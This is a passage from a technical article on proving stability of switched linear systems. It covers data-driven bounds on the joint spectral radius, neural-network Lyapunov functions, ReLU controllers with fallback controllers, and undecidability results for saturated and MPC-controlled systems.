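The register proof is much less fragile, because its numbers scale with z instead of becoming tiny relative to it. Blondel and Tsitsiklis show that the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas survives small errors in the matrices. That proof is contrived in a different way, since it needs a plant with many coordinates, coupled so that they encode a logical formula. It implies very little about the time a verifier needs for a plant with four or five coordinates.

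### Proving one particular system stable

The first step is to ignore the rule and look for a proof that ρ is below 1. If that fails, a proof of stability has to use the rule, and most of the certificates described so far cannot. Suppose that V(x) = V(−x) for every state x, as for any quadratic function or norm. If V falls whenever A₊ acts on a state with cᵀx ≥ 0, it also falls when A₊ acts on the negative of that state. V therefore falls under A₊ everywhere, and likewise under A₋, so the system would be stable under arbitrary switching.

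We therefore need a function that treats x and −x differently. For the running pair at a = 0.7, with A acting when x₂ ≥ 0 and B acting otherwise, one such function is

V(x) = x₁² + 2x₂² if x₂ ≥ 0, and V(x) = 4x₁² + 2x₂² if x₂ < 0.

A never makes x₂ negative, and it reduces x₁² + 2x₂² by at least 2%. B reduces 4x₁² + 2x₂² by at least 2%. If B makes x₂ nonnegative, V changes from the second formula to the first, which is never larger. V therefore falls by at least 2% at every step, although ρ is 1.13.

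Instability can also have a short proof. A finite sequence of modes may take a nonzero state to a multiple of itself, with a factor of at least 1. If the rule chooses those modes along the way, repeating the sequence gives a trajectory that never converges to zero. Under the second rule, alternating between the two modes gives such a sequence.

Neither search is guaranteed to succeed. The 1999 paper ends by recommending tools that can prove some hybrid systems stable and others unstable, but may be inconclusive for the rest.

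### Limiting the number of handovers

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by allowing only a fixed number of handovers, after which the active controller stays active regardless of the state. Every trajectory then converges to zero if and only if each controller is stable on its own, since any of them could be the last to act. Checking this takes one eigenvalue computation per controller, and the running pair at a = 0.7 passes.

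Boundedness is also decidable when the number of switches is capped. If the powers of each mode stay bounded, say with norms of at most C, then a trajectory with N switches has at most N + 1 stretches and grows by a factor of at most C^(N+1). If the powers of some mode are unbounded, using that mode alone gives an unbounded trajectory. An algorithm can check whether each mode's powers are bounded. Bell and colleagues describe their 2010 result as showing that boundedness is undecidable under such a cap, which cannot be right if taken literally.

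The journal version, *Decision Problems for Probabilistic Finite Automata on Bounded Languages* (Bell, Halava and Hirvensalo, 2013), considers products of the form M₁^j₁ M₂^j₂ ⋯ Mₖ^jₖ, in which the order of the modes is fixed and only their durations j₁, …, jₖ are free. It shows that whether the largest spectral radius of any such product is below 1 is decidable, but whether it is at most 1 is undecidable. These products correspond to a controller that repeats a fixed cycle of modes forever, with the same durations each time. The number of switches is fixed within each cycle, but not overall.

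The condition of being below 1 is decidable. It requires each mode to have spectral radius below 1, since the other durations can be zero. A long enough stretch in any one mode therefore makes the whole product small, so only finitely many combinations of durations need checking. When some mode has spectral radius exactly 1, a long stretch may not shrink the product, and infinitely many combinations remain to be checked.

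Those combinations can encode arithmetic. For example,

(1 1 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1)ˣ (1 0 0; 0 1 1; 0 0 1)ʸ = (1 x xy; 0 1 y; 0 0 1),

so two durations x and y produce their product in the top right corner. Larger matrices can combine sums and products into any polynomial. Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation. Bell and colleagues translate it into a question about probabilistic automata that read their letters in a fixed order. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2018) uses the same problem to prove that no algorithm can decide whether given matrices, multiplied in a fixed order with free nonzero powers, can equal a given target matrix. It encodes each sum and each product separately and places them in separate blocks of larger matrices.

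The result on automata implies that checking a stated safety limit is undecidable in general, even when the number of switches is capped. An automaton's acceptance probability is a linear function of its state, and no algorithm can decide for every system whether some choice of durations takes such a function above a given number. This holds even if the order of the modes is fixed and each mode acts only once. For example, we can find out whether a temperature stays bounded, but we may not be able to find out whether it stays below 90 degrees.

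The difficulty arises only if the state does not decay under some controller, for example because that controller holds a value constant. If the state decays under every controller, a long stretch under any one of them brings it close to zero, and an algorithm can check whether the temperature stays within any given positive distance of its target by trying finitely many combinations of durations. In that case, a cap on handovers makes all these questions decidable, though the number of combinations grows exponentially with the cap.

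The cap does not keep the peak small. For the running pair at a = 0.7, two steps in one mode can lengthen the state by a factor of 1.183, the most possible for any duration. Switching every two steps can achieve this factor in every period in one mode. The state can therefore grow to about 6.3 times its starting length before it decays with ten handovers, and to about 23 million times with a hundred.

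Requiring each controller to keep control for a minimum time can work better. If the minimum is five steps, every completed stretch shrinks the state by at least 12%, so the system is stable however many handovers occur. A minimum of four steps is too short for this pair, because repeating AAAABBBB still makes the state grow.

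## A switched system known only from data

The bounds on ρ so far are all computed from the system's matrices, but these are often unavailable when a component is sold as a sealed unit or trained from data. An engineer may still be able to set the component's state and record the next one. In *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems*, Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues (2018) bound ρ from such recordings with a stated confidence, without estimating the matrices or knowing which mode produced each recording.

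### From single steps to a bound on ρ

Each sample is a pair (x, y), where x is a starting state and y is the state one step later. Doubling x doubles y, so only the direction of x matters, and the method draws x uniformly from the unit sphere. The system picks a mode independently for each sample, and every mode has a probability of at least α.

For the running pair at a = 0.6, suppose a black box applies A or B with probability 1/2 each. Neither mode multiplies a vector's length by more than 0.9708, so the ratio of |y| to |x| is at most 0.9708 in any sample. An observer who sees only the samples cannot rule out larger ratios elsewhere. But if more than 7.6% of all possible transitions exceeded the largest observed ratio, the probability that 38 samples all missed them would be at most 0.924³⁸, or 5%. With 95% confidence, at most 7.6% of transitions exceed that ratio. Each mode accounts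 for half of the transitions, so each exceeds the ratio in at most 15.2% of directions.

Linearity limits how much a mode can stretch states in those directions. If a mode takes two states into a disc of radius 0.9708, it also takes every weighted average of them into that disc. It therefore takes the whole convex hull of the unit vectors that meet the limit into the disc. This hull is smallest when the bad directions form two opposite arcs, and even then it contains a disc of radius 0.9718. Each mode takes that disc into one of radius 0.9708, so it multiplies the length of any vector by at most 0.9708/0.9718, or about 0.999. The 38 samples therefore prove, with 95% confidence, that the system is stable.

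The 95% refers to the chance of drawing samples that give a valid bound. A valid bound holds for every starting state and switching sequence.

Many stable systems have steps that lengthen the state, so tracking its ordinary length would not show that they are stable. The method therefore fits an ellipsoid, given by V(x) = xᵀPx, using only the recorded states. It searches for the smallest γ for which some P satisfies V(y) ≤ γ²V(x) for every sampled state x and the state y that follows it.

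Fitting P to the samples weakens the evidence they provide. Berger, Jungers and Wang (2021), in *Chance-constrained quasi-convex optimization with application to data-driven switched systems control*, prove that at most d of the samples determine the solution, where d = n(n+1)/2 is the number of free coefficients in P. Deleting the others would leave it unchanged. If a large share of all transitions violated the fitted condition, the other N − d samples would all have had to avoid that share by chance. With 95% confidence, the violating share is at most the number ε that solves

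Σ C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)^(N−j) = 0.05, summed over j = 0, …, d − 1,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of N. An ellipsoid fixed in advance has d = 1, as in the example with the disc, and ε is then about 3/N. Fitting an ellipsoid in five dimensions makes d equal to 15 and ε about 22/N.

The bound on ρ is then

ρ ≤ γ/δ, with δ = √(1 − I⁻¹(s; (n−1)/2, 1/2)) and s = κε/α.

Here I⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularised incomplete beta function, which numerical libraries provide. If two equal, opposite caps of a sphere of radius 1 together cover a share s of its surface, their flat faces lie at distance δ from the centre. In three dimensions, δ is 1 − s. If s reaches 1, the samples give no bound.

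The factor κ measures how far the ellipsoid is from a sphere and equals the square root of det P/λⁿ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of P. A system from Kenanian and colleagues shows why the formula includes κ. Its only mode multiplies the first coordinate by 0.14 and the second by 1.35, so almost every trajectory diverges. Ordinary length grows in 47% of directions, but V(x) = 1,000x₁² + x₂² grows in only 1.8% of them, because its ellipse is so long and thin that the directions of growth lie in a narrow wedge around the vertical axis. Here κ is 31.6, and multiplying 1.8% by it gives 58%, which is again a cautious upper limit on the 47%.

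The samples also give a lower bound on ρ that holds whichever samples are drawn. They impose only some of the conditions that define the quadratic bound, so γ cannot exceed that bound, which is at most √n times ρ. Therefore ρ is at least γ/√n.

In *Comments on "Data driven stability analysis of black-box switched linear systems"* (2022), Guillaume Berger and Zheming Wang pointed out a gap in the original proof, which applied a theorem about convex problems to a non-convex problem. (They are not the Berger and Wang who proved the theorem on spectral radii.) The theorem on at most d samples repairs the proof and slightly improves the bound, provided that no mode is diagonalisable with all its eigenvalues equal in absolute value. This condition excludes pure rotations, for example, but few modes that arise in practice.

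### How the sample grows with the dimension

Suppose the fit gives γ = 0.9, so proving stability requires δ > 0.9. The table shows how many samples this takes at 95% confidence, with two equally likely modes and the best possible shape, a sphere (κ = 1).

| State coordinates | Coefficients of P | Share of directions that may fail for a mode | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 29% | 42 |
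| 3 | 6 | 10% | 208 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.7% | 837 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.45% | 3,015 |
| 6 | 21 | 0.58% | 10,100 |
| 8 | 36 | 0.094% | 98,400 |
| 10 | 55 | 0.016% | 847,000 |

In the table, each additional coordinate multiplies the number of samples needed by roughly three to five. This is partly because there are more coefficients, but mostly because caps of a fixed angle cover a rapidly shrinking share of a sphere as its dimension grows. When the matrices are known, semidefinite methods can bound ρ for a control loop with 110 coordinates in about five minutes. If the loop were known only from samples, more than 10⁴⁴ of them would be needed, according to the formula used for the table.

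Kenanian and colleagues tested the method on a system with four coordinates and six modes, whose ρ is 0.918. The upper bound first fell below 1 at 5,820 samples. They also simulated a control loop over a shared wireless channel, where the mode depends on how the channel's time slots are assigned, and certified its stability after about 500 samples. In 10,000 random test cases with a guaranteed confidence of 95%, the bound was correct 9,921 times. The method is conservative because the bound is calculated as if the bad directions lay in the worst possible place.

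With unlimited data, the bound approaches the quadratic bound, which can be larger than ρ. The pair C₁, C₂ scaled by 0.8 has ρ = 0.8 but a quadratic bound of 1.13, so this method cannot prove it stable from single steps, however many are recorded. Recording several steps per sample can overcome this, but each particular sequence of modes is then rarer, so the method needs more samples. *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees* (Rubbens, Wang and Jungers, 2021) replaces the ellipsoid with a higher-degree polynomial. *Black-box stability analysis of hybrid systems with sample-based multiple Lyapunov functions* (Banse, Wang and Jungers, 2022) extends the approach to constrained switching.

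### Choosing where to sample

Real systems often need far more samples than the table lists because their best ellipsoid is long and thin. With five coordinates and eigenvalues of P between 1 and 5, κ can be as large as 25, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to κ.

An experimenter who can choose the starting states can reduce κ by estimating the shape of the ellipsoid from early samples and then drawing further starting states from a distribution stretched to match. In coordinates that undo the stretching, the new starting directions are again uniform and the fitted ellipsoid is close to a sphere.

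Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2025), in *A Stochastic-Optimization-Based Adaptive-Sampling Scheme…*, compare ways of finding the right stretching on a consensus problem. In this problem, agents repeatedly average their values with their neighbours' while the network connecting them switches between three unknown layouts. The agents reach agreement exactly when a certain switched system with five coordinates is stable. The table gives the number of samples needed to certify stability with 95% confidence.

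| Sampling scheme | Samples |
|---|---|
| Uniform throughout | 5,400 |
| Stochastic gradient descent on log κ, with new samples for every step | 2,200 |
| One adjustment after an initial batch (an earlier scheme by the same group) | 1,600 |
| Small adjustments after every new sample, reusing all the old ones | 600 |

The scheme that needs the fewest samples is a heuristic, and nobody has proved that it finds the best stretching. A poor stretching would make κ large and the bound loose, but the bound would keep its stated confidence because the scheme computes it only from fresh samples drawn after choosing the stretching.

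When the ellipsoid is nearly spherical in the stretched coordinates, one can also use a sphere instead of fitting the ellipsoid. This raises γ a little but reduces d from 15 to 1, so ε falls from about 22/N to about 3/N.

### Identifying the matrices first

The methods so far compute a Lyapunov function directly from samples. Indirect methods first estimate the matrices and then analyse the estimated system. They long lacked a comparable guarantee, partly because identifying a switched system is itself NP-hard in general. *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (Vuille, Berger and Jungers, 2026) provides one and compares the two approaches.

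The method splits the samples into halves and uses one half to estimate the matrices with a heuristic. The heuristic starts from random matrices, assigns each sample to the matrix that predicts it best, re-estimates each matrix by least squares from its assigned samples, and repeats. It also discards the few samples that fit worst. Because the heuristic can fail, the guarantee relies only on the other half, in which the method counts the samples that no estimated matrix predicts to within a tolerance e. From this count it computes, with 95% confidence, an upper limit q on the share of all transitions that no estimated matrix predicts to within e.

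The observed next states contain noise, whose length exceeds some level W with a probability of at most p. Outside a small share of directions, each true mode then sends a state to within e + W of where some estimated matrix sends it. If the estimated system has quadratic bound γ, this gives

ρ ≤ (γ + (e + W)√r)/δ, with s = κq/(α(1 − p)),

where r is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P, and δ depends on s as before.

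Both routes require that the starting states be uniformly distributed on the sphere and that every mode have probability at least α. The noise must be independent of everything else, with a known limit on how often it is large. The direct route also requires the noise to have a probability density. The benchmark is again a five-coordinate consensus problem with three networks, each with probability 1/3. Starting states have length 1, and the confidence level is 95%.

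| Noise in the observed next state | Direct route | Indirect route |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.001 per coordinate | stable after about 2,200 samples | stable after about 800 |
| The same, but 1 sample in 250 has standard deviation 1 | no useful bound | proves stability |
| Uniform in a ball of radius 0.1 | stable after about 7,500 samples | not tested |

Vuille and colleagues set W to 0.004 for the Gaussian noise. They describe this as three standard deviations, but it is four, which also fits their stated p of about 0.006.

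The indirect route's advantage in the first row probably comes partly from testing a model that is already fixed. If no test sample exceeds the tolerance, q is about 3 divided by the size of the second half, or 6/N. For the direct route, q is 22/N because it has to allow for the 15 coefficients it fitted. The indirect route can limit the violating share to 0.75% with 800 samples, while the direct route limits it to 1% with 2,200. The indirect route was also much faster, because least squares takes less computation than a semidefinite program with a constraint for every sample.

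The direct route fails in the second row because its ellipsoid must contract on every sample, including the outliers. About nine of the 2,200 samples are outliers, and each typically displaces the next state by about twice the length of the starting state. No ellipsoid with eigenvalues between 1 and 5 can make most such steps look like contractions. The indirect route discards most outliers while identifying the matrices, but those in the test half still count as prediction errors, so q cannot fall much below 0.4% however many samples there are. By the formula, this alone raises the bound by at least 10%, so a system with ρ above about 0.91 would remain uncertified.

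The third row uses a new version of the direct bound. *Learning stability guarantees for constrained switching linear systems from noisy observations* (Banse, Wang and Jungers, 2023) gives an earlier version, which adds a margin of at least 0.1 to γ for noise of this size. More data does not reduce that margin, and the earlier bound never fell below 1. Vuille and colleagues avoid the margin with a symmetry argument. The states x and −x are equally likely, so noise pushes the observed next state outwards at least half the time. A transition that breaks the limit without noise therefore still breaks it at least half the time when noise is added. Doubling the violating share is thus enough to account for the noise, and that share shrinks with more data.

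This is a single benchmark with few coordinates, and the comparison leaves out adaptive sampling. The best adaptive scheme used 600 samples, but on a noise-free problem with different limits on the ellipsoid, so that figure does not show that the scheme would beat the indirect route here. Vuille and colleagues plan to make that comparison.

### When a mode never appears

The confidence figure depends on the assumptions about how the samples arise. Recordings from normal operation often violate the assumption that starting states are uniformly distributed on the sphere, since a well-controlled plant spends most of its time in a few typical directions. A small share of violating states in the recordings may then correspond to a large share of the sphere. If the distribution is known and its density is at least half the uniform density everywhere, doubling ε corrects for the difference, but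 no such correction exists if some directions never occur.

The minimum probability α matters even more. Suppose the rarest mode acts once in 1,000 steps and the engineer knows this. With five coordinates, s is then at least 22,000/N, so the method gives no bound until it has more than 22,000 samples.

An engineer who does not know about a rare mode may get a wrong bound. Suppose three common modes form a stable system, and a fourth, which doubles the state, acts once in 100,000 steps. A set of 2,200 samples has a 98% chance of missing the fourth mode. Someone who sets α to 1/3 can then compute a bound below 1 with a nominal confidence of 95%, although ρ is at least 2. Both Kenanian and colleagues and Vuille and colleagues therefore state the minimum probability as an assumption, which the samples cannot confirm.

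A backup controller that seldom takes over is a rare mode of this kind. If the engineer can force it to act during tests, the engineer can choose its probability and the problem disappears.

The method still works when the sign of cᵀx determines which controller acts, even though each controller then acts in only half of all directions. Each mode is linear, so its effect on −x is the negative of its effect on x. The samples therefore cover every direction for both modes, and the bound holds with α = 1/2. A backup controller that acts only in a narrow cone of directions does not give this coverage.

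### A neural network as the Lyapunov function

An ellipsoid has few coefficients, so a modest number of samples can bound how often it fails. A neural network can represent many more shapes. In *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions*, Debauche, Edwards and colleagues (2023) train networks to act as Lyapunov functions for switched linear systems and compare them with semidefinite methods.

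Their networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without constant terms, such a network computes a function V that is linear on each of finitely many cones and satisfies V(2x) = 2V(x). Training minimises the loss

L = the largest value of V(Mx)/V(x) over all modes M and all sampled states x.

L would be an upper bound on ρ if V were positive and the maximum were taken over all states, not just the sampled ones. Computing the loss requires knowing the effect of every mode on every sampled state, so the engineer needs either the matrices or a simulator that can run a chosen mode. The black-box methods require less information.

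Debauche and colleagues prove that a large enough network can reach any accuracy. By Rota and Strang's theorem, some norm gives a bound close to ρ, and a polytope with enough corners approximates that norm's unit ball. Known results give upper bounds on the number of faces and on the size of a network that can represent the polytope. The network has only ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 1 layers, but its width is on the order of the number of faces raised to the power 2n² + 3n + 1.

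For two coordinates and an accuracy of 10%, the theorem allows for a polygon with 200 sides and a network with three layers and a width of the order of 200¹⁵, or about 3 · 10³⁴. This is a worst-case guarantee and a poor guide to the size needed in practice. A regular octagon approximates a circle to within about 8%, and the networks in the experiments had between 5 and 30 neurons per layer.

The experiments cover two systems, each with 500 sampled states. One has two coordinates and two modes. The other extends the pair C₁, C₂ to eight coordinates and eight modes, and its ρ is again 1.

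| Method | Two coordinates, ρ = 8.6881 | Time | Eight coordinates, ρ = 1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ellipsoid | 9.5868 | 0.28 s | 2.4286 | 2.5 s |
| Sum of squares, degree 4 | 8.7203 | 1.5 s | 1.0006 | 258 s |
| Network, one hidden layer of 10 neurons | 8.6910 at best, 8.6969 on average | seconds to almost a minute | about half the runs above 1, the rest below | close to sum of squares |

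With two coordinates, the network's estimate is closer to ρ than the polynomial's but takes longer to compute. A network with five neurons is less reliable, averaging 9.0251 over 20 random starts. Adding layers did not help.

In eight dimensions, some networks satisfied the conditions on all 500 sampled states but violated them elsewhere, so their estimates were not valid upper bounds on ρ. The true value of ρ was 1, but about half the runs with 10 neurons ended below 1, and larger networks overfitted further. If we multiplied all the matrices by a number slightly above 1, the system would be unstable, but some of these networks would still give an estimate below 1.

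More samples reduce the overfitting, but then the network loses its speed advantage. Debauche and colleagues also penalised large weights and added new samples gradually during training. Together, these two changes kept the estimate from falling below ρ in one example, but the improved estimate still comes with no guarantee.

Fresh test samples could bound the share of states where a trained network fails, as they do for identified matrices. Turning that share into a bound on ρ is harder, because the argument with caps relies on the region where V is at most 1 being an ellipsoid, and for a network that region may not even be convex.

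One way to get a proof is to discard the network after training and keep only its values at the samples. The points x/V(x), one for each sampled state x, and their negatives are the corners of a polytope. If these points span the whole space, the polytope is the unit ball of a norm. Because a norm is convex, its largest growth under each mode occurs at a corner, so solving one linear program per mode and corner gives a valid bound.

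In an example with two coordinates and 100 samples, the network's estimate was 8.5788, 1.3% below the true ρ. The norm built from it gave a valid bound of 9.4157, 8.4% too high. The ellipsoid had given 9.5868 in less than a third of a second.

The gap between the estimate and the valid bound probably widens in higher dimensions, for the same reason that the direct route needs so many samples. Suppose V is close to ordinary length in eight dimensions, so that all the corners lie near a sphere. For the polytope to contain a ball of 90% of the sphere's radius, every direction must lie within 26 degrees of a corner. This takes at least 1,060 samples, even if placed perfectly.

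The alternative is to check the network V itself. A continuous positive function V proves ρ ≤ γ if V(2x) = 2V(x) and V(Mx) ≤ γV(x) for every mode M and every state x, even if V is not a norm. Both V(x) and V(Mx) are linear on each of finitely many cones, so one linear program per cone can check the inequality. There are at most 40 cones per mode with two coordinates and one layer of 10 neurons, but there can be up to 783 million with eight coordinates and 30 neurons.

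## A neural network in the loop with a fallback controller

A neural network can also be the controller, with a simpler, trusted controller as a fallback. Many such networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), like the networks trained as Lyapunov functions. If the plant is linear, a ReLU network makes the closed loop a switched system whose mode is determined by the state.

### One matrix for each activation pattern

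In a network with one hidden layer of h units and no constant terms (biases), each unit computes a weighted sum of the state coordinates. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it outputs zero. The activation pattern records which units are on. While the pattern stays the same, each unit's output is linear in the state x, so the network computes a linear command u = Kx. The gain K depends on the pattern, so each pattern has its own closed-loop matrix F + GK.

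A unit turns on or off where its weighted sum is zero. With two state coordinates, these points form a line through the origin, and h such lines divide the plane into at most 2h sectors. Five units therefore produce at most 10 of the 32 combinations of on and off. With h units and n coordinates, the maximum number of patterns is 2 · Σ C(h − 1, i), summed over i = 0, …, n − 1.

| State coordinates | Units | Patterns at most | On–off combinations |
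|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 4 | 10 | 260 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,320 | about 1 million |
| 10 | 100 | 3.8 trillion | about 10³⁰ |

As with any state-based rule, the loop is stable if ρ is below 1 for the set of all these matrices, but this test can be far too pessimistic. Write φ for the ReLU function, and let the plant be x(t+1) = a · x(t) + u(t) with two coordinates and the commands

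u₁ = a · φ(x₂) and u₂ = −a · φ(−x₁).

These two units have four patterns, one for each quadrant of the plane.

| State | Matrix | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | a · (1 1; 0 1) | same quadrant |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | a · (1 0; 1 1) | same quadrant |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ < 0 | a · (1 0; 0 1) | same quadrant |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | a · (1 1; 1 1) | both coordinates equal |

The top two matrices are the running pair, A and B. The bottom one has spectral radius 2a and is at least as large as the others in every entry, so ρ = 2a. At a = 0.7 this is 1.4, and the test over all patterns proves stability only for a below 0.5. The loop is actually stable for every a below 1. The bottom matrix acts at most once, because it makes the two coordinates equal, which moves the state into one of the top two quadrants. After that, the same matrix applies at every step, and its only eigenvalue is a.

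To prove this by computer, we can check which patterns can follow each pattern, then treat the loop as a system with constrained switching, as with rules on missed deadlines. In this example, the worst growth rate over the allowed sequences is a. For a larger network, finding the allowed transitions means solving a linear program for each pair of patterns. A state with four coordinates and a network with 20 units can require 5.4 million linear programs.

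### What a fallback can add

A proof that the network is stable by itself may no longer apply once a second controller can act. For the same plant at a = 0.7, the fallback u = −1.6x alone gives x(t+1) = −0.9x(t), so the state overshoots at every step but tends to zero. The same network is also stable on its own, but the state grows if the two controllers alternate.

| Step | Controller | State after the step |
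|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (1.000, 1.618) |
| 1 | network | (1.833, 1.133) |
| 2 | fallback | (−1.649, −1.019) |
| 3 | network | (−1.155, −1.868) |
| 4 | fallback | (1.039, 1.681) |

Four steps multiply the state by 1.039, and repeating them makes it grow without limit. Without the fallback, the network would apply A forever to a state with two positive coordinates. The fallback reverses the signs, so the network applies B on its next turn and A on the one after.

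With the milder fallback u = 0, the state obeys x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) and never changes quadrant. The combined system is then stable however often it switches between the two controllers. Whether a fallback is safe to combine with a network therefore depends on where it sends the state, as well as on its own stability.

### Saturation and the undecidability of stability

One might hope for an algorithm that takes the network's rule fully into account and always determines whether the loop is stable. For networks with biases, there is none. This follows from a theorem about saturated linear systems, which have the form

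x(t+1) = σ(A x(t)),

where σ leaves each coordinate unchanged between −1 and 1 and cuts it off at those limits. Eduardo Sontag conjectured that no algorithm can decide whether such a system is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that every trajectory tends to zero and small starting states stay small. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, proved him right.

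Near the origin nothing saturates, so stability there depends only on the eigenvalues of A. Larger states can behave differently. Let A = (3 −2; 4.5 −3). Its square is zero, so without saturation every state would reach zero in two steps. But A takes (1, 1) to (1, 1.5), which saturation cuts back to (1, 1), so the state stays there forever. The theorem holds even for matrices that, like this one, have some power equal to zero. But Blondel and colleagues show that stability is decidable for symmetric matrices.

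The proof makes a saturated system imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. If the tape contains only 0s and 1s, we can store the part to the right of the reading head as a number x in base 4, writing the digit 0 for the symbol 0 and the digit 2 for the symbol 1. The symbols 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0.2022 in base 4, or about 0.539 in decimal. Replacing x with 4x − 2 removes a leading 1, and replacing it with x/4 + 1/2 adds one.

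Leaving out the digits 1 and 3 creates gaps, so a continuous function can read the first symbol without error. If it is 0, x is below 1/4, and if it is 1, x is at least 1/2. The expression σ(8x − 3) is therefore −1 for a 0 and 1 for a 1. (The final construction has to remove constant terms such as this −3.)

Stability is a property of all starting states, so the proof needs more than the undecidability of the ordinary halting problem, which fixes one starting tape. Blondel and colleagues use Philip Hooper's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every internal state and every possible tape, including infinitely long ones. They use it to show that no algorithm can decide whether a continuous system made of linear pieces with constant terms has a trajectory that stays in a given hyperplane. The theorem on saturated systems follows from this.

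A search can still confirm the stability of every stable system. After one step, every state lies in the box with sides from −1 to 1. The search checks the eigenvalues of A and then computes which part of the box the state can occupy after each later step. If that part ever lies strictly inside the box, nothing saturates again and the state tends to zero. No search can confirm every case of instability. A search for periodic trajectories misses some unstable saturated systems, because their only periodic trajectory is the one that stays at zero.

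The search may also take an extremely long time. A linear system with n coordinates that takes every state exactly to zero does so within n steps. For infinitely many n, some saturated systems with n coordinates also take every state exactly to zero, but need more than 2ⁿ steps from some states. The same is true with any other computable function of n in place of 2ⁿ.

### From saturation to ReLU networks

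Two ReLUs and a constant reproduce saturation exactly:

σ(v) = φ(v + 1) − φ(v − 1) − 1.

At v = 3 this gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and at v = 0.5 it gives 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5. A network with 2n hidden units can therefore compute σ(Ax) for a state with n coordinates. If the plant is x(t+1) = u(t), the closed loop is the saturated system. An algorithm that decided stability for every linear plant with a ReLU controller would also decide it for every saturated system, which is impossible. Löfberg (2026) credits this observation to Korda in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*.

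Stability is undecidable for ReLU loops, which is a stronger limit than the results for arbitrary switching. Under arbitrary switching, it is still an open question whether an algorithm can decide if ρ is below 1. For a handover at a single linear threshold, only boundedness has been proven undecidable.

Blondel and colleagues prove the same result for continuous piecewise affine maps in three dimensions. Every such map is a difference of maxima of affine functions, and a ReLU can compute a maximum, since max(p, q) = p + φ(q − p). A plant with three state coordinates is therefore enough if the network can be as large as necessary. *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2000) shows that two coordinates are enough if the map can jump, as it usually does when a fallback takes over at a threshold.

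This argument depends on the biases, because without them doubling the state doubles the whole trajectory, and no such network can reproduce a cut-off at 1. The argument therefore leaves open whether an algorithm could decide stability for all networks without biases. A scaling property does not generally make stability decidable, though. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves undecidability for a class of continuous-time systems whose trajectories also keep their shape when the starting state is scaled.

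Replacing the network with a standard optimising controller does not avoid the problem. Model predictive control (MPC), which is widely used in industry, chooses each command by solving a small optimisation problem about the predicted future. Löfberg considers a plant x(t+1) = 2A x(t) + u(t) whose controller looks one step ahead. It minimises |u|² + |z|², where z is the next state and has to lie in the box. Since u = z − 2Ax,

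|z − 2Ax|² + |z|² = 2|z − Ax|² + 2|Ax|².

The best z is the point of the box closest to Ax, which is σ(Ax). Stability under MPC is therefore undecidable too, even though the optimisation here is easy and always has exactly one solution. Another of Löfberg's constructions needs only three state coordinates and six inputs.

### Tests that can prove stability or instability

*Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) gives a stability test for continuous-time loops without biases. The test can be useful even though it may be inconclusive. The plant obeys dx/dt = Ax + Bw, where w lists the ReLU outputs. The ReLU inputs are z = Cx + Dw, so units can also feed into one another.

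The test uses the fact that, for every unit, w = φ(z) exactly when w ≥ 0, w ≥ z and w(w − z) = 0, so it does not need to list the patterns. For example, take dx/dt = −x − 3w with w = φ(x). The function V(x) = x² then changes at the rate −2x² − 6xw. Since w(w − x) = 0, we have xw = w², so the rate is −2x² − 6w², which is negative unless x is zero.

For larger systems, a solver looks for a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx and a combination of these facts that together prove V always decreases. The condition is a linear matrix inequality, meaning that a matrix depending linearly on the unknowns must have no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. With two state coordinates and five units, this matrix is only 7×7.

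If the solver finds no such V, the loop may still be stable. Nishinaka and colleagues then solve the dual problem, which always has a solution in this case. If that solution is a rank-one matrix, it gives a direction h and a rate λ ≥ 0. A trajectory starting at h then follows e^(λt)h and never converges to zero. If the rank is higher, they solve larger programs that add further conditions on such a trajectory.

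They report four examples, each with two state coordinates and five units.

| Units feed into one another | Proof of stability | Proof of instability | Growth rate λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | found | not needed | – |
| no | not found | at the first order | 0.104 |
| yes | not found | at the first order | 0.081 |
| yes | not found | at the third order | 0.486 |

An older set of conditions, designed for a wider class of nonlinear functions, could not prove that the system in the top row is stable. The instability of the system in the second row is easy to check by hand, because only one unit is on along the growing direction, (−0.628, −0.778). A state of this second system that starts from (1, 1) tends to zero, so a few simulations could miss the instability.

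The instability test finds only trajectories that move outwards along a fixed ray, so it cannot detect a loop that spirals outwards through several patterns without ever growing along a ray. Even for growth along a ray, Nishinaka and colleagues have no proof that the larger programs eventually succeed.

The stability test is also limited because its V takes the same value at x and −x. The two-unit network from earlier shows the effect in discrete time. The network applies A to states with two positive coordinates and B to their negatives, so V would have to decrease under both A and B for all positive states. This is impossible once a reaches 0.618, because alternating A and B then keeps the state positive without shrinking it. Below 0.618, ordinary length works as V, which improves on the limit of 0.5 for arbitrary switching. The loop is stable until a reaches 1, but no quadratic function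 can prove this between 0.618 and 1.

### A class of networks with an exact condition

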